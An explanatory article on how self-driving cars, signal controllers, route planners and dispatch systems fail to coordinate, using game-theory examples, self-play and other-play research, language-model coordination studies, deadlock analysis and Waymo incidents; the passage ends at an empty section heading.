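# Coordination failures among self-driving cars, traffic control and other autonomous systems

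## The systems that share the road and how they can fail together

A coordination failure in road traffic is a jam, a collision or a blocked street caused by the way systems interact, when none of them has broken down. Suppose a driverless taxi stops because its software cannot interpret the scene ahead. The signal behind it keeps releasing cars into the same block, a navigation app keeps recommending the street until its speed estimates update, and an ambulance ends up in the queue. The taxi, the signal and the app have each done what their designers intended, but different organisations built them and nobody designed how they would work together. Similar problems arise among drones, satellites and aircraft, and regulators have worked on them in aviation for decades.

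### The parties and what each one controls

Five kinds of system make most of the automated decisions on a city street.

| System | Observes | Decides | Aims at | Who builds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving system: the hardware and software that drives a car without a human driver | Nearby road users, lane markings and signals, through cameras, radar and often lidar (laser ranging); usually a stored map | Steering, braking and speed, many times a second | Progress towards the destination at low risk of collision, within traffic law | Waymo, Tesla, Baidu, Pony.ai and other developers |
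| Fleet operator: the company that runs many driverless vehicles and answers for them | Position and condition of its own vehicles; ride requests | Which car serves which rider, where idle cars wait, when to withdraw from an area | Short waits, many paid trips, few incidents | Usually the developer, sometimes with a ride-hailing partner |
| Signal controller: the software that decides which approach to a junction gets a green light, and for how long | The clock; vehicles at detectors near the junction; pedestrians' push buttons | Order and length of the green phases | Low total delay, or steady flow along a main road | Specialist manufacturers, for public road agencies |
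| Route planner, such as Google Maps or Waze | Speeds of the phones and cars that use it; reported closures | The route it recommends to each user | The shortest predicted trip for that user | Mapping companies; some fleet operators, for their own cars |
| Emergency dispatch | Calls for help; position and status of ambulances, fire engines and police cars | Which unit goes, and often by which route | Short response time | Software vendors, for public agencies |

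Fleet operators also employ remote assistance staff, who help vehicles from a distance, usually without steering them. A car that comes to a coned-off lane can send camera images to an assistant, who confirms that the lane is closed or proposes a path, and the automated driving system then does the driving. One assistant serves many cars, which works as long as they do not all need help at once.

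Few of these systems receive direct information about what the others are about to do. A signal controller can detect a car but cannot distinguish one that is about to move from one that has aborted its trip. A route planner has the destinations of thousands of drivers but cannot influence the timing of the signals along their routes. Many cities do let an approaching fire engine request a green light, but a dispatcher who wants a driverless taxi out of the way usually has to telephone the company that runs it.

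### Driverless fleets in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless fleet in the United States. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) also reports a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Most of the cars work in a few cities. Bloomberg estimates that more than 1,200 were in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix at the start of September (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). At that density, the cars regularly meet each other as well as human drivers.

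Fifteen is the best-supported count of Waymo's cities, though published counts differ. Compton counted 14 on 2 September, after Denver, San Diego and Tampa had opened (*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Las Vegas opened on 14 September, bringing the total to 15, and Paoletto also gave 15 in mid-November (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Herger counted 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September and 16 two weeks later (*Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, 2026).

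Three Chinese companies operate on a comparable scale. According to Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026), Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles in 13 countries at the end of July, and Baidu's Apollo Go had reached 30 cities by October. Huxiu adds that the rivals' busiest operating areas overlap.

In Texas, Austin and Dallas also have driverless cars from two developers on their streets. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's for one week in the autumn of 2026, although Waymo still drove seven times as many nationally. Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater without pedals or a steering wheel, also runs in Dallas, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, and Herger's list gives Waymo about 100 cars there.

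Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death, and 82% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, and the human benchmark excludes freeways. These figures measure how one car fares in traffic and provide little information about coordination. The comparison includes only crashes that involved contact with the Waymo vehicle, because police records omit vehicles that made no contact. This is a fair way to match the two sets of data, but it leaves out cases where a driverless car stops suddenly and causes two other cars to collide, or holds up a fire engine for five minutes. The reduction is also smaller for front-to-rear crashes, where the outcome depends on how two vehicles in line respond to each other. Waymo counted 88 such crashes with injuries against an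 expected 169, a fall of 48%, compared with a fall of 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections.

### Miscoordination and conflict of goals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, criticizes the AI field as a whole for building and testing systems in isolation, even though those systems will soon have to interact. It classifies the resulting failures by the parties' objectives.

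Miscoordination is failure among systems that want the same outcome but act incompatibly. Two cars meet head-on in a lane without markings, both want only to get past, and one swerves to its left while the other swerves to its right. Conflict of goals, which Hammond and colleagues call simply "conflict", is failure among systems that want different outcomes and leave everyone worse off than necessary. Two cars reach opposite ends of a gap between parked vans, each wants to go through first, and they end up nose to nose in the middle. The technical version of "worse off than necessary" is that the outcome lies off the Pareto frontier: some other outcome would have been better for at least one party and worse for none. (There is a third category, collusion, for settings such as markets where the public wants the systems to compete.)

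The first category strictly requires identical preferences, which two cars with different passengers do not have. Hammond and colleagues still treat two autonomous vehicles on the same road as close enough to having a common interest, because a collision would harm either of them far more than a risky overtaking manoeuvre could help. The boundary of the category therefore depends on the stakes. The same two cars can share a goal when a crash threatens and have opposed goals a minute later, when the only question is which one waits.

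The two problems have different remedies. When the parties share a goal, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since nobody has a reason to lie or deviate. If their goals differ, "I am going first" may be a bluff. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, except in situations that demand split-second decisions or where communication would take too many resources. Much of driving fits that description. They also think more capable systems could make conflicts of goals worse.

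### Keep left or keep right

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others choose, can represent both examples as small tables. In the first, cars A and B approach each other on an unmarked road, and each must keep to its own left or right. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Passing safely is worth 1 and colliding is worth 0.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
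|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An equilibrium is a state in which no party gains by changing its own behaviour alone. Leaving aside random choices, this table has two equilibria, both cars keeping left and both keeping right. If both keep left, a car that switches to the right alone goes from a 1 to a 0, and the same is true in reverse. Each equilibrium is a convention, one of several equally good ways to act that works only if the other parties use it too.

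The table also shows how a system can pass every test on its own and still fail alongside a different system. If one developer's cars always keep left and another's always keep right, each system scores 1 whenever it is tested with copies of itself, but both score 0 when they meet on the road. More testing with copies would not reveal the problem, and an engineer inspecting either system would find no fault in it.

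Testing a system in isolation is enough in games where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, such as chess. An equilibrium strategy in these games guarantees at least a certain result whatever the opponent does, so a developer can perfect a chess program without ever seeing the program it will face. Hammond and colleagues point out that this approach does not carry over to games of common interest, because they often have a vast number of incompatible solutions. In the table above, a car that tosses a coin between left and right gets an average of ½ against any partner. No other strategy guarantees more, but the car still crashes half the time.

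Developers test self-driving cars among human drivers and in simulated traffic, but they can seldom test them against a competitor's next software release. Hammond and colleagues simulated the kind of clash that can result, using two language models trained on opposite rules for making way for emergency vehicles.

Learning during operation is of limited help because, when several systems adapt at the same time, it can be unclear whose action caused a good or bad result. Researchers call this difficulty credit assignment. For example, the cars in two fleets might both be too hesitant when they merge. If each company notices the delays and makes its cars more assertive, both fleets could become too assertive, even though each correction was sensible given the behaviour the company had recorded.

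### Who goes first at a narrow gap

In the second table, two cars face each other across a gap wide enough for one. The car that goes first gets 4 and the one that goes second gets 1. If both wait, neither gets through and each gets 0. If both go, they collide and each gets −15. The numbers are arbitrary, since which outcomes are stable depends only on their order.

| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
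| A waits | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |
| A goes | 4, 1 | −15, −15 |

Again there are two equilibria in which neither car acts at random: A goes while B waits, or B goes while A waits. Unlike in the first table, each one favors a different car. Identical software also makes the problem at the gap worse, although it solves the one on the unmarked road by keeping both cars to the same side. At the gap the cars must do different things, and two copies of one program in mirror-image positions have no basis for choosing different roles.

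In the only equilibrium that treats the two cars alike, each goes with the same probability *q*. Waiting and going must then have the same average payoff, or a car could gain by changing its choice. Waiting yields 0 if the other car waits and 1 if it goes, which averages *q*. Going yields 4 if the other car waits and −15 if it goes, which averages 4(1 − *q*) − 15*q*. Setting the two averages equal gives *q* = 0.2. Both cars then wait 64% of the time, exactly one goes 32% of the time, and they collide 4% of the time. Each car's average payoff is 0.2, which is less than the 1 it would get by letting the other car go first.

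On a real street, something usually breaks the symmetry. One car arrived earlier, is climbing a hill, or has a driver who flashes the headlights.

### The traffic light as a coordinating signal

A traffic light at the gap can break the symmetry by showing green to A and red to B half the time and the reverse the other half. A car that faces red can infer that the other has green and will go, so it gets 1 by waiting and would lose 15 by going. A car that faces green can infer that the other will wait, so it gets 4 by going and would get nothing by waiting. Neither gains by disobeying, even with no police watching. Each car now averages 2.5 instead of 0.2, and there are no collisions.

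A traffic light helps without adding road space, by giving each side a different instruction and assuring both that the instructions are compatible. It would be useless if it showed both cars the same colour. The economist Robert Aumann developed the general theory, called correlated equilibrium, in the 1970s. Hammond and colleagues list such a "correlation device", alongside communication, as a way for parties without a shared history to coordinate.

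If A gets green for a fraction *g* of the time, its average payoff is 1 + 3*g* and B's is 4 − 3*g*. The total is always 5, so changing *g* only shifts benefit from one approach to the other. The light removes the danger of a collision or a standoff, but the two approaches still have opposed interests over timing. The signal controller sets the timing to minimise whatever its owner has chosen. When the lights go out, the cars face the original payoffs with no signal to coordinate them. Paoletto mentions that Waymo cars stopped at intersections during a power cut in San Francisco.

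### Rules written for people who improvise

Traffic law coordinates drivers much as the light does. The rule to keep right, or left, selects one equilibrium of the first table for a whole country, and priority signs assign the roles in the second. Law and signals already let strangers coordinate millions of times a day without any prior agreement. Researchers call it zero-shot coordination when an AI system does this with an unfamiliar partner.

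Legislators and traffic engineers wrote the traffic rules for human drivers and didn't spell out in detail what drivers could work out for themselves. Someone who finds a fallen branch across the lane checks for oncoming traffic and crosses the solid line. A driver at a red light with a fire engine behind edges into the junction, and drivers on the cross street see why and wait. Drivers also make eye contact, wave each other through, and obey construction workers whose gestures appear in no manual.

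An automated driving system has only what its developers trained or programmed into it, plus whatever remote assistance can add in time. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep encountering situations for which they have no script. Developers do write more scripts, but each company writes its own, and where the law doesn't cover a situation, companies have no legal duty to make their solutions compatible.

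## Vehicles that follow different conventions

Incompatible conventions can arise without anyone choosing them. Self-play, a common method of training software to act in groups, tends to produce them because the software trains only with copies of itself.

### How training with copies settles on a convention

In self-play, one program controls every vehicle in a simulation and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Take the unmarked road from the previous section, where two oncoming cars score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that early in training the program keeps left with probability *p*. Because both cars run the same program, keeping left scores *p* on average and keeping right scores 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.51, keeping left scores slightly more, so training raises *p* a little. That increases the advantage of keeping left, and the process continues until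 the program always keeps left. If *p* starts at 0.49, the program ends up always keeping right.

The result therefore depends on the seed, the random numbers that start the training run. Over many runs, about half the programs end up on each side, and each program safely passes copies of itself.

Researchers use two scores to detect the problem. A system's self-play score is its average result when all the other parties are copies of it. Its cross-play score is its average result with systems trained or built separately. On the unmarked road, the trained programs have a self-play score of 1 and a cross-play score of ½. A large gap indicates that a system relies on conventions its partners lack. However, a system can have a small gap and still perform poorly. The coin-tossing car from the previous section, for example, scores ½ on both.

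The gap can be very large when there are more than two parties. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, placed four agents in the centre of a small grid and rewarded them for reaching four different destinations. The agents could divide the destinations in 24 equally good ways. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs. The researchers then trained agents alongside partners that lost points for entering certain states, which pushed the partners into other ways of dividing the task. These agents scored 982 with copies of themselves and 957 with agents from other runs, which had received the same kind of varied training.

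### How often different conventions meet

Let *q* now be the share of vehicles that follow convention A, while the rest follow convention B. If two vehicles meet at random, the chance that the first follows A and the second follows B is *q*(1 − *q*). The reverse case is equally likely, so the pair clashes with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*).

| Share following A | Random pairs that clash | Encounters in which an A vehicle clashes | Encounters in which a B vehicle clashes |
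|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 99% | 1% |
| 10% | 18% | 90% | 10% |
| 30% | 42% | 70% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Clashes are most frequent when the two conventions are equally common. When one is less common, the cars that follow it clash more often than the others. A newcomer with few cars therefore has a strong reason to adopt the majority's convention, if its engineers can work out what it is, while the majority has little reason to change. Two large fleets of equal size have equal reason to switch and no obvious way to decide which should.

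Agreement becomes less likely as the number of conventions or vehicles grows. With three equally common conventions, two randomly chosen vehicles follow different ones two times in three. If 10% of all vehicles follow convention A and the rest follow B, the chance that four vehicles arriving at a junction include both kinds is 34%.

These figures assume that vehicles mix at random, but real fleets concentrate in particular cities and districts. They also count only encounters in which the convention matters, which excludes, for example, two cars in marked lanes with a working signal. When conventions do clash, the usual result may be a few seconds of hesitation. The calculation should also include human drivers, whose convention is the majority one as long as they make up most of the traffic.

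### An ambulance behind two cars

Hammond and colleagues simulated two drivers that followed different conventions for letting an emergency vehicle pass. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on question-and-answer pairs about driving rules. One copy learned the American rule of moving right, and the other learned to move left, which the researchers took as the Indian rule. In each run, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A separate model, GPT-4 Vision, described the scene in words, and each driver chose an action, such as changing to the right lane or holding its speed. A run counted as a failure if the drivers' choices conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

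The mismatched pair failed in 31 of 40 runs, while untuned GPT-3.5 models failed in 2 of 40. That difference is far too large to be chance. It shows that drivers that mostly cooperate can end up mostly obstructing each other when they are trained on different rules, even if each rule works well enough when everyone follows it.

The experiment is weak evidence of how often this would happen on a street. The researchers chose rules that conflict, so the failure rate partly reflects how consistently each model applied its training. Models that followed the two rules perfectly could have failed more often. The researchers report no runs with two American-tuned or two Indian-tuned models, which would have separated the effect of the mismatch from any side effect of the tuning. The models are also several generations old, and they picked from a short list of manoeuvres instead of steering. Hammond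 and colleagues call it a simple experiment that may not reflect cases with complex sensors or continuous control. A company that brings cars to a new country would adapt them to local traffic law, so trouble is more likely where the law allows several responses and two companies in the same city have chosen different ones.

Software trained to control simulated vehicles can also follow a convention where it doesn't apply. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), researchers tested a driving policy, the rule that chooses a vehicle's actions based on its observations, in a simulated Boston after it had been trained for Singapore's left-hand traffic. In one scene with four cars, a car drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. After the researchers adapted the policy to Boston, all four cars in that scene kept right and reached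 their goals.

An earlier experiment found no visible clashes between agents from different training runs. *Nocturne* (2022), which introduced a driving simulator, trained agents from five seeds, then filled traffic scenes with half the vehicles from one seed and half from another. The paper cautioned that its agents still failed often in scenes that required interaction, and that incompatible conventions might appear only once agents became good enough to need them.

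### Removing arbitrary choices with other-play

One response is to change training so that it stops rewarding arbitrary choices. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed such a method in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* and gave autonomous vehicles from several firms as an example of its use. They asked which training method independent designers should agree on if they cannot agree on the behaviour itself.

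Their simplest example has ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever without communicating, and they score 1 if they choose the same one and 0 otherwise. If the levers are identical, they can only guess, and they match one time in ten. If a match on one of the levers is worth only 0.9, a program trained by self-play avoids that lever, because it can score the full 1 with a copy of itself on any of the other nine. But two strangers who choose among those nine match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the 0.9 lever, which they can both identify without prior agreement.

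Other-play leads a program to this choice by scrambling the labels during training. The designer lists the symmetries of the task, which are the ways of renaming its parts that leave the task unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine identical levers is a symmetry. Each copy then trains under its own random renaming. Lever 3 for one copy may be lever 7 for the other, so always pulling lever 3 succeeds only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever stays recognisable under every renaming.

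*J*(π₁, π₂) is the average score when the first party follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂. Self-play searches for the pair of policies that maximizes *J*(π₁, π₂). Other-play searches for the pair that maximizes the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π₂) is π₂ after the renaming.

Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and exchange a limited number of hints. The symmetries come from the card colours, which can be swapped without changing the game. Twelve agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 23.97 when paired with copies of themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another (cross-play). In one pair, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read it as "play your second card". Other-play raised the cross-play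 score to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. Adding an extra training task, predicting which cards were playable, raised the cross-play score to 22.07. Other-play also helped with human partners. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

The designer has to know the symmetries in advance, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, point out that finding them is computationally hard. They instead trained a series of agents, each learning to play well with the agent one level below. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this and got cross-play scores below 3, but Cui and colleagues got competitive scores by training all the levels at the same time.

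Other-play does not help on the unmarked road, because left and right are interchangeable and every strategy averages ½. It helps only if the cars have an option that is distinct in the way the 0.9 lever is, such as slowing to walking pace until the other car has visibly picked a side. Both sides also need to use the method, since a player that chooses the 0.9 lever earns nothing if its partner chooses a different one. Hu and colleagues proved that when one designer uses other-play, the partner's designer can do no better than to use it as well, but the proof assumes that neither side has meaningful labels for its actions. Roads have many such labels, including signs, lane markings and the words of the traffic code.

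### Language models and the light switch

Language models work from written descriptions, so they can use labels that other-play is designed to ignore. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this helps the models coordinate with unfamiliar partners. In one test, a game called Cat and Dog, Alice can see whether a cat or a dog is behind a wall, Bob cannot, and the two share a score.

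| Who moves | Action | Effect on the shared score |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Ends the game | +1 |
| Alice | Removes the wall, so that Bob sees the animal | −5 |
| Alice | Turns on a light on Bob's side, or leaves it off | 0 |
| Bob | Declines to guess | +0.5 |
| Bob | Guesses correctly | +10 |
| Bob | Guesses wrongly | −10 |

Removing the wall is the safe choice because Bob then sees the animal and guesses correctly, so the pair earns −5 + 10 = 5 without any convention. The light could earn them 10 if both take "on" to mean the same animal. If Bob acts on the light and shares Alice's convention with probability *s*, using the light earns an average of 10*s* − 10(1 − *s*) = 20*s* − 10, which beats 5 only when *s* is above 0.75. Between strangers with no reason to favour either meaning, *s* is ½ and the average is 0, which is worse than ending the game at once.

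The models often used the light anyway. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then chose "on" for cat as the usual mapping. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on" for dog the natural convention. When Hayler and colleagues had five models write programs to play both roles, the programs averaged 9.75 when paired with copies of themselves and −0.51 when paired with programs from other models. Some programs followed alphabetical order and matched cat with "on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which matched cat with "off". Alphabetical order would give the opposite result in a German description, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

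GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of nine small tasks even when each was paired with itself. The rates in those seven ranged from 4% to 53%, which Hayler and colleagues considered high because they wanted rates near zero in tasks this simple. The exceptions were a repeated lever game and a narrow tunnel in which one agent has to let the other through.

Newer models did not reliably do better. When it had a cat or a dog to report, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in at most 11% of trials. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 never removed it at its lowest reasoning setting but removed it in 74% of trials at its highest. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually made the safe choice.

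Hayler and colleagues then added a short set of shared principles to every model's instructions. The principles rule out any action that depends on a convention with an equally good alternative, or on a division of roles that the players could just as well reverse. With these principles, all 16 pairings of four models earned 5 in every game of Cat and Dog. Failure rates fell in six of the nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

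The principles also made the models too cautious. In a ten-round version of the game, players can try out a meaning for the signal and keep it if it works. Grok averaged 96 points without the principles but only 50 with them, because they led it to take the safe option in every round. In a task with a bridge that collapses if two agents stay on it together, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30% because each agent waited for the other to start. The principles did little for the programs except in Cat and Dog and one other game. Any benefit also depends on separate developers agreeing to use the same text, though that is easier than agreeing on every manoeuvre.

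### Coding agents that test and revise

A second study from the same Oxford group reached a much more favourable result. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave language models a programming environment and up to two hours to write, test and revise a policy. The models could run each policy only with copies of itself, but were told to make it work well with unfamiliar partners. Each run started afresh with differently worded instructions.

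The main test was Overcooked V2, a simulated kitchen in which two cooks must divide the work. The table lists the self-play score, then the cross-play score. Cross-play here means playing with partners from other runs of the same method.

| Method | Demo Cook, simple | Demo Cook, wide | Grounded, simple | Grounded, ring | Test-time, simple | Test-time, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 149 / 47 | 162 / 62 | 122 / 4 | 121 / −9 | 121 / −3 | 175 / −11 |
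| Claude Fable 5.1 as coding agent | 200 / 196 | 212 / 203 | 134 / 134 | 158 / 130 | 174 / 172 | 231 / 218 |

When paired with an unfamiliar partner, the coding agent loses little of its score, whereas other-play loses most of it. Fixed habits would not be enough in the two "test-time" kitchens, because the cooks must form a convention during the game. Policies from models made by different companies also worked together. The pairing of Claude Fable 5.1 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, and weaker models scored lower. Memory of the benchmark probably explains only part of the success, since GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens and the agents also did well in two new ones.

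GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 took part in both studies, so newer models cannot be the only reason the results differ. In Cat and Dog, they had to commit to a single move without a trial. As coding agents, they could find and fix weaknesses in a policy, and Chirra and colleagues found evidence that this revision was essential to consistently high cross-play scores. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners to test its own policy against. A game of Overcooked also lasts long enough for one cook to see what the other is doing and adjust, which Bob cannot do in Cat and Dog with a single flash of light.

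The objective mattered too. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models produced policies with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. By the same logic, a developer that uses a very capable model to tune its own fleet could end up with cars that coordinate well with each other but less well with other companies' cars.

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, Claude Fable 5.1's policies averaged 14.87 points with a bot that follows conventions human players use. The average rose to 20.25 with a written description of those conventions, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with itself. A published driving convention might similarly help developers if it covered the situation in question.

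Neither study establishes what would happen in traffic. Their players share one score and know the rules exactly, while cars from competing companies want to reach different places and perceive one another imperfectly. Average scores are also a poor guide to safety. A policy that keeps 98% of its score with strangers has done very well in a kitchen game, but the missing 2% could matter a great deal if it consisted of collisions. Chirra and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence of safe coordination with people. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026), five language models generally struggled to coordinate with humans in encounters between a vehicle and a pedestrian. GPT-5.4-Mini reduced collisions but passed first less often.

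### Self-play on the streets of Tartu

Researchers also use self-play to train driving policies without recordings of human drivers. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) did this on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to eventually run a real car. Each training episode placed 32 vehicles in an area of 200 by 200 metres. The same policy drove every vehicle, but its priorities varied at random from one vehicle to the next, so some put avoiding collisions above almost everything else and others nearly ignored collisions.

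That policy developed its own convention for who gives way. The researchers staged 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line on a side road, timed so that the two would collide if neither changed speed. No collisions occurred, but in 59% of the meetings the car on the main road gave way, even though the stop line required the other car to do so. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one meeting. The reward contained no penalty for ignoring a stop line, and two copies of the policy could avoid each other without using the line. A human driver on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait.

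The policy had trouble among vehicles it did not control. In the driving simulator CARLA, it sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was coming the other way. Both cars braked in time, but then neither did anything to clear the road. In a separate test based on recorded traffic, in 11% of the failures the researchers examined, the policy moved into another vehicle's lane and was hit from the side or behind. Sisask and colleagues conclude that their policies rely too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles, which copies of the policy had usually provided in training.

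Self-play does not always produce such poor results. Gigaflow, an earlier system with a model about ten times larger, scored 93 on a CARLA benchmark where the better-travelled of the two Tartu policies scored 29, and it had few collisions with vehicles it did not control. Its best-known figure, more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, comes from self-play, so it measures how well Gigaflow drives among copies of itself.

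Sisask and colleagues suggest training larger models for longer, explicitly rewarding the policy for obeying traffic rules, and adding human driving data, which would expose the policy to conventions that people already use. Rewards for some rules are difficult to write. For example, the researchers have not yet found a general algorithm for determining whether a car gave way at a stop line.

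## Vehicles that block or wait for each other

In the Tartu study, two simulated cars braked in front of each other and then did nothing to clear the road. They were in deadlock, a state in which each party waits for another and none can move. Even two cars with compatible conventions can block a street this way if they are equally willing to give way.

### Two cautious cars at a narrow gap

Suppose two self-driving cars running the same program reach opposite ends of a gap between parked vans at the same moment. Each car stops if the other might enter the gap, starts once the other has stood still for two seconds, and brakes if it detects the other moving. Each takes half a second to detect movement.

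1. Both cars stop.
2. After two seconds, each has seen the other stand still, so both start.
3. Half a second later, each notices that the other is moving, and both brake.
4. Both cars are stationary again, slightly closer together, and the two-second count restarts.

After enough rounds the cars are nose to nose and one has to reverse. More caution does not help, because if each car waited for the other to go through first, much as the agents at the collapsing bridge did in the previous section, neither would start.

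The cycle ends when one car starts more than half a second before the other, because the slower car then detects this in time and stays where it is. If one of the cars came from another developer and waited three seconds, it would let the other go first, and the cycle would end in the first round. Two copies of the same program wait equally long from nearly the same moment, so they lack the accidental differences that often break ties between unrelated cars.

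Remembering earlier rounds doesn't help either. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* that two copies of the same system in mirror-image positions also have the same history, so without randomness they keep acting alike. A slight asymmetry in the street makes no difference if it is smaller than the sensors' error or the cars' reaction time.

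### Waiting in a circle

Three or more cars can deadlock even if no two of them block each other. Car A needs the space that B occupies, B needs C's space, and C needs A's. No car can move until the one ahead does, and there may be no car that can detect the whole circle. Giving way does not resolve the deadlock because every car is already waiting.

A traffic rule can create such a circle. In some countries, drivers at an unmarked crossing must give way to cars on their right. If four cars arrive together from four directions, each has another car on its right, and if all four obey the rule, nobody moves. Human drivers usually solve this by waving someone through.

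Computer scientists know the same problem from programs that compete for memory or files. It occurs only when four conditions all hold. On a road, these are that each space holds only one car, cars keep their space while they wait for the next one, nobody can take a space away from a car, and the cars are waiting for each other in a circle. Removing any one condition prevents or ends the blockage. A driver who stays out of a junction until the exit is clear removes the second, and a tow truck removes the third.

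### Rules, numbers and coin tosses

A fixed rule, such as "the car nearer the gap goes first", works as long as both cars agree on which is nearer. When their distances are almost equal, measurement errors can lead both cars to calculate that they are nearer, or both that they are farther away. Qi and colleagues simulated two cars in a narrow corridor, each programmed to give priority to whichever was nearer. The cars succeeded in 76 of 100 runs, and the failures came from cases where their distances were almost equal.

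Two cars can use unique identifiers, such as registration numbers, to settle which goes first. If each knows the other's number and the car with the lower number goes first, exactly one car always has priority. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems break ties similarly, using aircraft addresses. Cars would need a reliable way to read each other's numbers, and their developers would have to agree on whether the lower or higher number gets priority.

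Two cars that are waiting for each other can break the tie by chance. Suppose that in each round, each car independently goes with probability ½. Exactly one car goes in half the rounds, so breaking the tie takes two rounds on average. In a quarter of the rounds both cars stay, which only delays them. In the remaining quarter both go, which risks a collision. This happens at least once before the tie is broken in one encounter out of three.

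If each car instead goes with probability *p* in each round, the chance that exactly one goes in a given round is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so it takes an average of 1/[2*p*(1 − *p*)] rounds for one to go alone. The chance that both start together at least once before then is *p*/(2 − *p*).

| Chance that each car goes | Average rounds until one gets through | Encounters in which both start together at least once |
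|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 33% |
| 20% | 3.1 | 11% |
| 10% | 5.6 | 5% |

A lower *p* makes simultaneous starts less frequent but waits longer. No value of *p* above zero eliminates simultaneous starts, so the cars must be able to abort a start safely. At 5 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared travels about one metre before it stops, so two cars approaching each other need more than two metres between them. The cars' programs must also draw their random numbers separately, or two copies will draw the same result every time.

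### Incidents within one fleet

From 28 July 2024, Waymo robotaxis in a San Francisco car park repeatedly honked at one another at night, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. Waymo had recently added a feature that sounded the horn when another car reversed too close. A spokesperson quoted in The Verge's *Self-driving cars* said the feature worked well in the city, but that the company had not expected it to trigger so often in its own car parks. There, the reversing car and the honking car were usually both Waymos, and heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes chain reactions of honking.

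Waymo changed the software, but NewsNation reported that the honking continued after at least two updates. TechCrunch's *The Waymo robotaxi honking problem has been resolved for real this time* later reported another fix. Qi and colleagues cite a video of honking Waymos as an example of deadlock, but the press coverage is mainly about noise. The episode is better evidence that a feature that works well in mixed traffic can cause problems when most nearby vehicles run the same software.

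On 6 December 2025, two empty Waymos touched during a multi-point turn on a dead-end street in San Francisco, and a third, coming downhill, could not get past. The cars blocked residents from driving out. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* quotes Waymo's description of "minor contact at low speed". SFist could not determine how long the blockage lasted, or whether a person in a high-visibility vest who came to the scene worked for Waymo or for the city's transport agency. The street had begun to clear by the end of a bystander's second video, but neither outlet established whether staff moved the cars or the cars drove themselves away.

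Bystanders filmed only the aftermath, so it is also unclear whether the two cars had been giving way to each other before they touched. After the contact, the blockage probably continued because one car was waiting for a person, and a tie-breaking rule would not have made it move. That car played a message saying that it could not move and that help was on the way.

### A robotaxi and a delivery robot

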